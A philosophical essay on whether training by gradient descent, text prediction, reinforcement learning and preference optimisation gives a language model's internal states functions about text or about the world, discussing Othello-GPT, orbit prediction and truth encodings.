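Gradient descent computes its changes, whereas mutations are random. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes optimise something and so create a clear sense of a goal. But Newton's method also optimises something, so optimising may not be enough to confer functions. Arthur compares gradient descent to the selective breeding of animals, which also biases the search. Breeders, though, choose among animals that exist, whereas gradient descent moves a weight in a direction that nobody has tried. A selected function is an effect that something *had*, and gradient descent may respond only to effects that a change *would* have.

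However, the calculation starts from what the network did. Suppose S adds *v* × *s* to the score for "Canberra", where *s* is how active S is and *v* is the weight that connects it to the score. When "Canberra" comes next in the text, the loss changes with *v* at a rate of (*p* − 1)*s*, where *p* is the probability the network gave "Canberra". If *p* is 0.7 and *s* is 2, the rate is −0.6, and the update increases *v*. If S was inactive, *s* is 0 and *v* doesn't change. The first update to *v* can't be due to any past success, since S may not yet have influenced the output. Over thousands of updates, though, S does influence the output, and its influence affects whether later updates strengthen, preserve or remove the weights that produce it.

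### Reinforcement learning and the replicator equation

In reinforcement learning, the model does produce rival answers. It may answer "Canberra" on some attempts and "Sydney" on others, and the training program scores what it wrote. Let *p*ᵢ be the probability of answer *i*, *r*ᵢ its reward, and r̄ the average reward of the model's answers. On one way of updating the model,

rate of change of *p*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − r̄)

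Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it for the share of a population that belongs to each type, with fitness in place of reward. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives it for the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how far the probabilities move rather than the scores. Each answer's score then rises at a rate equal to its reward. Softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, makes each probability proportional to the exponential of the score. That exponential therefore grows like a population with growth rate *r*ᵢ, and dividing by the total to get a probability subtracts the average reward from that rate.

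Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.5 each and rewards of 1 and 0, so the average reward is 0.5. The first answer's probability changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25, and the second's at a rate of 0.5 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25. A step of size 0.1 changes the probabilities to about 0.525 and 0.475. For larger steps, *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) gives a rule that multiplies each probability by the exponential of the product of the step size and the answer's value, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Under this rule, a step of size 1 changes them from 0.5 each to about 0.73 and 0.27.

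The ordinary gradient favours the same answer, but more slowly. From a probability of 0.5, the better answer gains at a rate of 0.125, half as fast. From 0.01, it gains at about 0.0002 instead of 0.0099, so a good answer that the model rarely gives spreads about fifty times more slowly. The match with evolution is also an idealisation for real models. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives it for the case where each answer has a score that can change independently, but a language model's answers share weights. For PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics* (2021) derives the replicator form in the limit of continuous time, with estimated values in place of true ones.

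Even pre-training can be made to fit the equation. In the earlier example, the text continues with "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. Suppose the model gives each word a probability of 0.5. If a word's reward is its frequency in the text divided by the probability the model gives it, the rewards are 1.4 for "Canberra" and 0.6 for "Sydney", with an average of 1. The replicator equation then gives changes of +0.2 and −0.2, the same as a natural-gradient update on the loss. The changes stop at 0.7 and 0.3, where both rewards are 1. Sex ratios settle in a similar way, because parents who have more offspring of the rarer sex have more grandchildren. But the model in this example never wrote either word, so a process can fit the equation without any variants being tried.

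Reinforcement learning therefore more plausibly counts as selection. The model produces successful and unsuccessful answers, and the successful ones become more common because they succeeded. Millikan counted conditioning by reward as a source of functions. Garson adds, in discussing drug addiction, that when rewards strengthen one behaviour over another, the favoured behaviour gains a function even if every change in the underlying synapses is construction. By the same reasoning, a model's disposition to answer "Canberra" can gain a function through reinforcement learning whether or not its weights undergo selection. Whether S also gains one depends on what S contributes to the answer.

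### Learning from feedback

Shea's theory avoids much of this dispute because it treats learning from feedback as a source of functions separate from natural selection and doesn't require a population. Pre-training could qualify as learning from feedback because each prediction is compared with the actual next token, although the prediction changes nothing outside the training program.

Dretske's approach also seems to allow this. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) argues that networks trained by supervised learning and by reinforcement learning both meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Butlin thinks that only networks trained by reinforcement learning are agents, since only that kind of training is sensitive to what an output leads to later. But an item can have a function without belonging to an agent,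 as a heart can.

Selection was supposed to exclude things that merely keep themselves going from having functions, and a theory based on feedback needs another way to exclude them. Garson recalls an example in which a leaking hose in a laboratory knocks out every scientist who tries to fix it. The leak persists because of this effect, but knocking out scientists isn't its function. Learning from feedback can strengthen a disposition after success and weaken it after failure, over many trials, whereas nothing adjusts the leak according to how well it knocks people out.

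On this test, gradient descent is like the octopus, not the leak. A strict follower of Garson can still object that pre-training lacks a well-defined set of rivals. But the requirement for rivals was meant to ensure that an item persists because of its effects and not merely because it is active, and the loss ensures this in another way. The case that gradient descent confers functions is therefore good, though it relies more on consequences than on close similarity to natural selection.

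### Credit and by-products

The loss is a single number for the model's prediction, and S is one of very many states that contribute to that prediction. S has a function only if training kept it because of something it did, rather than because it occurred alongside something else that was useful.

In natural selection, useless traits often come along with useful ones, as when hearts that pump harder also thump louder. Frank's version of the Price equation separates the two by measuring how fitness varies with each trait while the other stays fixed. If this slope is 0.1 for pumping and zero for thumping, and each trait has a variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.9 between them, then average pumping rises by 0.1 and average thumping by 0.09. Selection *of* louder hearts therefore occurs even though selection is *for* pumping alone.

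In its simplest form, gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in that weight alone would affect the loss, so one weight can't be carried along with another in this way. By-products appear among the activations instead. Suppose the weights that produce S also activate another unit, T, to which no later layer responds. A probe might read the capital from T as accurately as from S. But the update to an earlier weight adds up its effects along every path to the output, and the path through T contributes nothing, so training keeps T only because it keeps S.

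T may begin to affect the output during training. If a connection runs from T to the score for "Canberra", gradient descent will adjust the connection's weight whenever T is active and the loss isn't yet zero, even if the weight starts at zero. Once T affects the output, training can preserve it for that effect, and T may gain a function of its own.

Reinforcement learning assigns credit less precisely when the reward applies to a whole response. If a response begins with "Certainly!" and goes on to give the right answer, the update makes both more likely. If "Certainly!" is equally common in right and wrong responses, this effect tends to cancel out over many samples, because the average reward of responses containing it equals the overall average. If it is more common in right responses, its probability will rise even though it didn't contribute to the reward.

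To show that training kept S for an effect, researchers would need evidence that S had the effect during training, that the effect lowered the loss or raised the reward, and that updates acting through that effect preserved the weights that produce S. A probe can't establish any of this, since it may read information that the network never uses. If altering S changes the output, then the finished model uses S, but this use may not explain why S is there. A more direct test would be to train a second copy of the model while blocking updates from passing back through S. If S formed and lasted just as well, its effect on the output would not explain its presence.

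## The view that text prediction confers functions only about text

In pre-training, a state can influence the updates only through its effect on the probabilities of next tokens. Some philosophers conclude that the states of a purely pre-trained model can have functions only about text. On this view, even if researchers showed that pre-training kept S because of something S did, S would represent at most that "Canberra" is a likely next word. These philosophers can accept that gradient descent confers functions, but they deny that it gives S the function of representing Australia.

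### Language models and chatbots

An older argument for a similar conclusion starts from language models' lack of direct contact with the world. Williams recounts a thought experiment by Bender and Koller in which two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus listens in and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. Its replies seem sensible, but it has no way of connecting the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a model trained only on text is in the same position.

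*Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (Butlin 2021) compares two systems that both deal only in text, and Butlin does not treat their lack of contact with the world as the decisive obstacle. One is an imagined chatbot for medical triage. It asks a patient about symptoms, works out a likely diagnosis and recommends what to do, and it might also alert the emergency services. The likeliest way to do this is to build up a record of the patient, for example that there is a red patch of skin on the calf and that the patient lives in the tropics. The diagnosis will probably be right if the record is accurate and wrong if it is not. On Butlin's theory, what a part of a system represents depends on what matters to the function of the whole, so the record represents skin and not merely the word "skin".

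The other system is GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Its function is to produce probable continuations of text. Butlin argues that to do this, it seems to need only information about which words are in its input, their order, and what tends to follow them. GPT-3 may therefore represent the words "skin", "red" and "rash", but not skin, redness or rashes.

Butlin argues that GPT-3's score of 64.3% on a trivia test doesn't show that it knew about more than words, because likely sequences of words correlate with facts. Asked who was king of England immediately before John, GPT-3 might answer "Richard I" because it represents that John succeeded Richard, or because it represents that sentences to that effect are common. Butlin favours the second explanation, partly because we can expect GPT-3 to repeat common misconceptions. That is weak evidence, since people repeat misconceptions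 too, and someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia still has a belief about Australia.

A further objection is that people can use GPT-3 for non-linguistic purposes. Butlin distinguishes an artefact's proper function, the intended performance that guided its makers, from an expedient function, a use that did not influence how they made it. Butlin holds that only proper functions determine content, because we attribute content to explain behaviour that an earlier process shaped. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) rejects this reliance on history.

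Butlin's definition may be broader than intended. Developers may pre-train a model because they want it to answer questions, and may choose its training text accordingly. Answering questions would then be part of the performance that guided them, and so part of the model's proper function. Williams's argument avoids this problem because it depends on what changes the weights, regardless of what the developers want.

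### What causes each update

Williams imagines that Poland's capital has moved to Kraków without anyone noticing. A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital but succeeds if its task is to predict the next word. Following Shea, Williams uses the history of training to determine which task the model has. In pre-training, the probability of words given the preceding words drives the updates.

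The case is even clearer if pre-training continues after the move. The updates keep favouring "Warsaw" until the news spreads and writers switch to "Kraków", and then they start to favour "Kraków". The move affects the weights only by affecting what people write, and a false rumour would have the same effect if enough writers believed it.

A false but common continuation can even make training penalise the true one. Suppose that 80% of the relevant texts say "Sydney" and 20% say "Canberra", and that nothing earlier in a text shows which it will be. If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of *p* and "Sydney" the rest, then

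average loss = −0.2 log *p* − 0.8 log(1 − *p*)

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 3.69 |

The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the text. A model that is almost certain of the truth has more than seven times that loss, and about four times the loss of a model that is almost certain of the falsehood. On average, the loss changes with the score for "Canberra" at a rate of *p* − 0.2. At a probability of 0.99 the rate is 0.79, so training lowers the score until the probability falls to 0.2. Every figure in the table would be the same if Sydney really were the capital and the texts stayed the same.

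Pre-training selects against many falsehoods, but only because they are unlikely to appear in text. It penalises unlikely truths in the same way.

A fly and a pellet may look alike to a frog, but only the fly feeds it. Whether the object was food therefore affected which frogs survived, even when it didn't affect their signals. Pre-training has no counterpart to this. The sentence "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" is true before the move and false after it, but it produces the same update both times if the weights are the same. Millikan's theory, which gave the frog's signal the content "food", therefore seems to give S a content about text. When the later layers used S to raise the probability of "Canberra", this reduced the loss if "Canberra" came next and increased it if "Sydney" did, whichever city was the capital.

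One could object that people write "Canberra" largely because it is the capital, so the fact is still among S's causes. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) calls such links to the world "inherited ancestry" and contrasts them with the direct coupling that teleosemantics needs. Cojocariu argues that the theory owes its credibility to the case of animals without language, which evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses this credibility when the selection is for linguistic adequacy.

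However, the fact can't be excluded merely because it is further back in the causal chain. A fly affects the frog's eye only through light, and the frog's signal is still about the fly. A better argument for the text-only view is that the frog's success depended on the object even when the light was the same, whereas in pre-training the facts make no further difference to success once the text is fixed.

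### Contents about words

If S does not represent a fact about Australia, the text view has to specify what it represents instead. The most detailed proposal concerns word embeddings, lists of numbers that stand in for words in a network's calculations. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory applies a consumer-based theory to one algorithm for producing embeddings and classes them as pushmi-pullyu representations, Millikan's name for representations that both describe something and direct a response to it. On this account, embeddings describe the contexts in which words appear.

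Mallory also argues that transforming one embedding into another corresponds to transforming the content of the first into that of the second, much as changes in a bee's dance correspond to changes in the location of nectar. Williams mentions a finding by Mikolov and colleagues that could illustrate this. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". On Mallory's account, this sum would correspond to a relation between the contexts in which the four words occur, rather than a relation between kings and queens.

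*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reaches a similar conclusion about states inside large language models. It argues that current models face serious difficulties in meeting the teleosemantic requirement of a suitable selection history. It concludes that activation vectors and features (patterns that researchers pick out within activations) in a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics, or which words tend to appear together. S would then represent that "Canberra" tends to appear with "Australia" and "capital". The paper holds that fine-tuning redirects these vectors and features towards human beliefs.

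Taken narrowly, "appearing together" is too simple to describe what models do. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports experiments with tasks that resemble small invented languages. When an instruction conveyed an abstract relation between the meanings of verbs, the model's output shifted strongly in the requested direction. The paper concludes that the model was using something more abstract than the co-occurrence of tokens, but still a statistical pattern in language. The text view can therefore allow for abstract contents. For example, S might represent how people tend to complete questions about Australia's capital, however the questions are worded.

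*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) gives a more sweeping version. It argues that if models have any implicit beliefs, these are about statistical correlations between tokens. It applies this to fine-tuned models too, arguing that training is token prediction "from start to finish". That description fits supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the same loss, but not reinforcement learning.

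### Information about the world

The text view is compatible with models carrying information about things outside language. Williams describes an experiment in which Abdou and colleagues gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, prompts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They compared the resulting activations with a standard system that assigns each colour a position in three dimensions. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant. Williams also discusses an experiment in which Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes that could read the locations of landmarks and the dates of events from a model's activations.

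On the text view, such matches are by-products. People's use of "turquoise" and "navy" mirrors relations between the colours, so activations that match the use of the words will also match the colours to some extent. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about capitals, arguing that the occurrence of "Paris" with "France" and "capital" is a pattern in language about the world, not in the world itself. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, accepts that models can encode regularities relevant to the world, but objects that models acquire these by predicting text and not through "truth-governed inquiry".

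A researcher could therefore use S to learn Australia's capital even if S has only text content, just as a forester can use a tree's rings to learn its age even though recording age isn't the rings' function. High scores on factual questions don't refute the view either. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a system can be competent in matters concerning the world without representing the world, at least where the competence is understanding.

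### The functions of intermediate states

The main weakness of the text view is that it infers the contents of a model's parts from the task of the whole model. Butlin admits that such inferences are uncertain. The triage chatbot's task, for example, concerns a patient's health, but to perform it the chatbot must also represent the words the patient types. If a system with a non-linguistic task can have states about words, a system with a linguistic task may be able to have states about other things. Similarly, evolution kept the frog's visual system because it helped frogs reproduce, but nobody infers that the frog's signal represents offspring.

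Williams accepts that this is possible for a model that has only been pre-trained. Suppose the model has to continue a text by someone who knows little geography. It might first represent which cities really are capitals and then make its answer less accurate to match the writer. Or it might rely directly on statistical links between country names and city names. In both cases the overall task is to predict text.

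Both could be possible with the same outputs. Suppose that reference works continue with "Canberra" 95% of the time and careless posts only 20% of the time, with "Sydney" making up the rest, and that the context shows which kind of text it is. To match these frequencies, the model has to score "Canberra" 2.94 above "Sydney" in reference works and 1.39 below it in careless posts. One network could do this with S, which adds 2.94 in both kinds of text, and a second state that subtracts 4.33 in careless posts. Another could have a separate state for each kind of text, one that adds 2.94 and one that subtracts 1.39. Both networks produce the same probabilities, so they always have the same loss.

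S raises the probability of "Canberra" even in careless posts, where the model favours "Sydney". Once the model's probabilities match the frequencies, the average update is zero, so training does not tend to remove S. The calculation with 80% and 20% therefore shows that pre-training penalises a truthful *output* when most texts are wrong, but not that it removes every internal state that matches the truth.

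The example also doesn't show that S has world content. S may represent Australia's capital, or it may represent the name that careful writers use for it. If Australia moved its capital and careful writers hadn't heard, a state that kept favouring "Canberra" would still help the model predict their texts. The text view is therefore consistent with a state like S, but its defenders can't establish S's content from the loss alone. They also have to show that S was useful because of a pattern in text and not because of the fact that helped produce the pattern.

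Goldstein and Levinstein try to refute the claim that language models don't represent the world because nobody trained them to. The main arguments for their position rest on Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in a board game, and on the idea that a model can compress text better by capturing what produced it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, but they hold this view "more tentatively" than their argument from fine-tuning and find it most plausible in formally constrained domains. The position and rules of a board game determine which moves are legal, but nothing comparable makes people write "Canberra" when they name Australia's capital.

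## The view that text prediction can select for states that track the world

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that pre-training adjusts a model only according to how well it predicts tokens. But they argue that in some domains the most efficient way to predict tokens is to track what the text is about, and that training then keeps certain internal states because they do this. If so, some states of a purely pre-trained model have world-involving functions, meaning that whether the states fulfil them depends on how things are outside language.

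### The argument from pre-training

The argument separates two kinds of function. A model's proximate function is to predict the next token. Its ultimate functions are the broader goals that it achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing real events accurately. In the same way, a heart circulates blood by contracting. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A pre-trained model's proximate function is to predict the next token.
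2. The world has left its mark on text, because people use language to describe the world and to act in it.
3. A network needs fewer parameters to keep track of the conditions that gave rise to such text than to memorise strings of words.
4. Training therefore keeps some internal states because they carry information about those conditions.
5. A state that training keeps because it carries information about something has the function of carrying that information.
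6. So some states of a pre-trained model have functions that concern the world, and they misrepresent when the world doesn't match them.

Coelho Mollo and Millière support the second step by pointing out that the order of words often mirrors the order of events, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and that words for closely related things tend to appear near each other. Defenders of the text-only view can accept this, since they also allow that text carries information about the world. The two sides disagree about the third and fourth steps.

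In Goldstein and Levinstein's shorter version, the function of a configuration of weights is the role it plays in reducing the loss. Representing the world can be part of that role because it is a means of predicting words. For example, some grasp of physics makes it easier to predict the words of a physics textbook. This doesn't show that any state represents the world, because storing word statistics also reduces the loss.

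On the text-only view, the fourth step fails because facts make no difference to the loss once the text is fixed. But this fixes more than we fixed for the frog. A frog's signal depends on the light that reaches its eye, and its success depends on what then reaches its stomach. Similarly, a model's states depend on the preceding words, and its success depends on the next one. If we fix only the preceding words, as we fixed only the light for the frog, the facts do make a difference. If Australia's capital had been Melbourne, most writers would have written "Melbourne". The two cases still differ in that the fact affects the next word only through what writers believe, as in the example of Poland's capital moving unnoticed, whereas a pellet's nutritional value doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

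### What efficiency favours

Coelho Mollo and Millière base the third step on the fact that there are far more ways to describe states of the world than there are states. Suppose a model has to name the capitals of 200 countries in response to 50 wordings of the question. Memorising every combination takes 10,000 associations. A model that recognises the 50 wordings as the same request and then looks up one of 200 answers needs about 250.

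Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite a result by Delétang and colleagues that minimising the loss is equivalent to compressing the text as far as possible. An efficient code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token that the model gives probability *p*, which is the loss on that token in different units. They add that, for data from a structured domain, the most efficient compression follows the causal structure that generated the data.

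The compression result is weaker support than it seems, because the number of bits doesn't include the size of the model. A network large enough to memorise its whole training text could have a very low loss without tracking anything in the world. Saving parameters matters only if the network is too small to memorise everything, or if something else in training, such as weight decay, favours simpler solutions. Large language models are usually too small, since their training text is so long.

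The example of the capitals also fails to show that the network's states track the world. The 200 stored answers could be the countries' capitals or the names people usually give when asked for a capital, and both take the same number of associations. Efficiency favours states that abstract from wording, but on the text-only view states can have abstract contents too. The argument therefore needs cases in which tracking the world takes fewer resources than tracking any pattern in text.

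### Othello-GPT

The best-known evidence comes from Othello, a game played with black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so whether a move is legal depends on discs all over the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. The main training set contained 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without any games that begin with C5, one of the four possible first moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

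They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which use a single direction in the activations for each answer, were wrong on more than 20% of squares. A slightly more complex probe was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights.

To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output for one disc changed. They then compared the model's top-ranked moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing and wrongly included moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. Over 1,000 positions that can't occur in play, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59.

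Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same model. As Coelho Mollo and Millière report, it has directions for "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means the player about to move. This explains why the linear probes failed. The players alternate, so a disc that is "mine" is black on one turn and white on the next, and no single direction stands for black. Changing a disc's encoding from "yours" to "mine" changed the model's predictions to match the altered board. The code also suits the layers that use it, because whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player who is moving.

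In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the result to seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' features to the board without supervision, and say that the models learned very similar features. Results were weaker with games played by humans, possibly because there were far fewer of them. When Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on about 112,000 championship games, its top choice was illegal 5.17% of the time, and their best probe was wrong on 9.4% of squares.

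### The board or the legal moves

The results for impossible positions are hard to explain if Othello-GPT merely memorised which strings of moves are legal, because no legal string leads to those positions. The model seems to work out legal moves from separate information about each square. However, training on random games does not reward the model for distinguishing two boards that allow the same next moves, since the correct prediction is the same for both.

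Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether models trained on Othello also rely on the board when they learn something new. They randomly labelled each board position 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labelled examples and examined its labels for other sequences of moves, repeating the process 100 times. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to sequences that lead to the same position, but often different labels to sequences that lead to different positions. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. Without any training on Othello it scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had made it worse at telling positions apart.

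The models tended to treat two positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a model to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

This suggests that training on prediction preserves only as much of the board as prediction requires, but it doesn't refute the claim that some states track squares. By the last layer, the network may have reduced the board to a list of moves, and new learning may build mostly on that list. In Li and colleagues' model, the probe's error rose from 1.7% in the seventh layer to 4.6% in the eighth and last. A state in a middle layer could still have the function of tracking a square for the layers that calculate the moves.

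A deeper problem is that the list of moves determines where every disc is, because the rules and the starting position never change. Each disc's position therefore always matches some complicated property of the list, and a state that tracks one also tracks the other. Goldstein and Levinstein make a related point when they compare the rules of Othello to a language in which some moves are grammatical and others aren't. They doubt that modelling such a game is enough to show that a model understands physical processes. A program generated the games in Li and colleagues' main training set, so no physical board was involved.

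If the lists instead came from a scorer who watched real games and sometimes wrote down the wrong square, later moves would still depend on the real board. A model could then reduce its loss by working out where the discs actually were, even when the list implied otherwise.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether accurate prediction leads a model to the causes behind its data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences, each giving the positions of the planets in a different solar system at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which according to Newton's law is

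*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The forces the model predicted did not obey this law. The researchers searched for formulas that fitted its predictions and found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave Newton's law every time.

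In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of this failure to the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and made each bin a separate token, with nothing to indicate which bins were neighbours. The trained network had only partly recovered their order. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training inputs. Their models then predicted orbits by fitting ellipses, as Kepler had done. When they also limited the models to the most recent positions, they found representations of Newtonian forces. With Newton's laws, one can calculate a planet's next position from its last two, but a model with a long record of positions can continue the curve without calculating forces.

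Training a network to predict therefore doesn't reliably lead it to the causes of its data. Which regularity it finds depends on its design and on how developers present the data. This weakens the third step of the argument if "the conditions that gave rise to the text" means the text's underlying causes. But the network's states could still be about more than tokens, just as Kepler's ellipses described the planets' orbits even though he didn't know the law of gravitation.

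### How a state that marks truth can emerge

Unlike discs and planets, much of the text that language models learn from makes claims. Researchers have found that a direction in a language model's activations often separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that prediction can produce such a direction because true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the Earth is flat, so a state that marks the first claim as false helps to predict the second.

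As evidence, they report that pairs of "certain-false" events occur within the same news article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support, because these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report about several cancelled concerts would contain several "certain-false" events.

Their experiments are more informative. Each training example contains two subjects and two attributes, as in "Australia, Canberra, Nigeria, Abuja". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it has received will predict the second attribute better. If there are very many possible attributes, its average loss on that attribute falls by

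−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

The saving is 0.69 if half the examples are true, 0.06 if 99% are, and zero if all are.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the right attributes within about 1,000 batches of examples. Its activations separated true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At roughly the same time, it began to predict the memorised answer with less confidence when the first pair was false.

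They worked out the mechanism in a simplified version. The network combines the attribute it has memorised for the first subject with the attribute in the text, giving them opposite signs. If the two match, they largely cancel, and if they differ, both remain. A later step rescales all the activations to the same length. When the first pair has cancelled, this magnifies what is left, so the network predicts the second attribute more confidently.

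These results come closer than the Othello results to the evidence needed to establish a selected function, because they cover training as well as the finished network. The separation appeared at about the time it began to reduce the loss. When ρ was 1, the separation could not have reduced the loss, and it didn't appear in the fully trained network, although it did appear in the simplified version.

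Small models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained on factual sentences went through the same two phases. They also tested Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta. Putting two false sentences before a factual one, instead of two true ones, made the right answer about 4.5 times less likely. Shifting the activations towards the "true" side tended to make the right answer more likely again. Ravfogel and colleagues regard their mechanism as a proof of concept and doubt that real models use exactly the same one.

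### When the text is systematically wrong

In this theory, the "true" attribute is the one that occurs most often with a subject in the training data. If the examples that counted as true had paired Australia with Sydney, the network would have learned to treat "Canberra" as a sign that a text is unreliable.

If some writers are more reliable than others, text prediction can sometimes favor a state that tracks the truth over one that tracks the most common answer. Suppose that 20% of writers always name capitals correctly. The other 80% always say "Sydney" for Australia and get half of the other capitals right. After "Canberra", the next capital in a text is certain to be right, whereas after "Sydney" it has only a 50% chance. A state that groups "Canberra" with other right answers therefore helps with prediction, even though most writers say "Sydney". But it helps only because the careful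 writers say "Canberra". If they all said "Melbourne" instead, the state would group "Melbourne" with the right answers.

Efficiency doesn't generally favour truth over a shared mistake. If every text gives the same wrong capital, storing the right one as well takes extra capacity without lowering the loss. A mistake that conflicts with much else in the text may be an exception. Suppose everyone wrote that Sydney was the capital of Australia but also described the parliament, the ministries and the embassies as being in Canberra. A state that tracked the real seat of government would help to predict all of these descriptions, and the model could learn separately that the texts call Sydney the capital. A mistake about an isolated fact, such as the date of a minor battle, wouldn't conflict with other text in this way.

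### The restriction to limited domains

Most text is much messier than a list of moves in a game, so Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that pre-training presumably gives internal states content about the world only in limited domains, where predicting tokens provides the right kind of learning signal.

One way to identify these domains may be to check whether the training data depended on writers' beliefs. In the simulated games and orbits, the state of the board or the planets governed what came next without anyone having to believe anything. The same would be true of a weather station's automatic log included in a model's training text. But the text about capitals that shaped S depended on what its writers believed.

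Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that world-involving functions may also arise while a trained model processes a prompt. Pre-training involves many implicit tasks, from which a model can learn how to infer a new task from a few examples. In an experiment by Patel and Pavlick, the examples paired colour names with numerical colour codes. Goldstein and Levinstein report that GPT-3 could work out codes for shades of blue from examples of only red shades. Patel and Pavlick also used rotated versions of the colour space to check that the model hadn't simply memorised the codes.

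Coelho Mollo and Millière count this task as world-involving because the right code depends on the colour. However, a prompt changes only the activations, not the weights, so no state persists because it succeeded. On a theory based on selection history, such a state could at most have a function derived from a mechanism that pre-training had kept for inferring tasks. It would still be an open question whether pre-training kept that mechanism for tracking the world or for continuing text.

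Because functions depend on history, the restriction also implies that two identical models can differ in content. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to have the same weights as one that has also been post-trained. On their view, the first model has only the world content that pre-training gave it, so a state that got its world content from preference tuning in the second model has none in the first, even though its activations and effects on the output are the same in both.

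## The view that feedback on accuracy confers truth-directed functions

Pre-training favours states that track the world only where doing so helps to predict text, but post-training can reward a model for being right. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider this their most straightforward argument that language models have world-involving functions, even though post-training is a small part of training, which some critics think disqualifies it as a source of such functions. Their argument starts with answers rated by human judges, but developers also score answers against proofs, test results and later events, which makes the reward depend less on what people believe.

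### Ranking answers by truthfulness

Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a model that has already learned to follow instructions. Judges compare its answers and rank them only by which contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. A training program then applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from Rafailov and colleagues that adjusts the model directly from the rankings, without first training a second network to predict them. For one pair of answers, the loss is

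loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(*a*) / π₀(*a*)) − log(π(*b*) / π₀(*b*)) ] )

Here *a* is the answer the judges preferred and *b* the one they rejected. π(*a*) is the probability the model now gives to *a* in response to the prompt, and π₀(*a*) is the probability given by a frozen copy from before this training. The logarithm of their ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between this logarithm for *a* and the one for *b* into a number between 0 and 1, which is higher the more training has favoured *a* over *b*. The constant β sets how much a given departure from the frozen copy counts. With a larger β, a smaller departure lowers the loss by the same amount, so the model stays closer to the copy.

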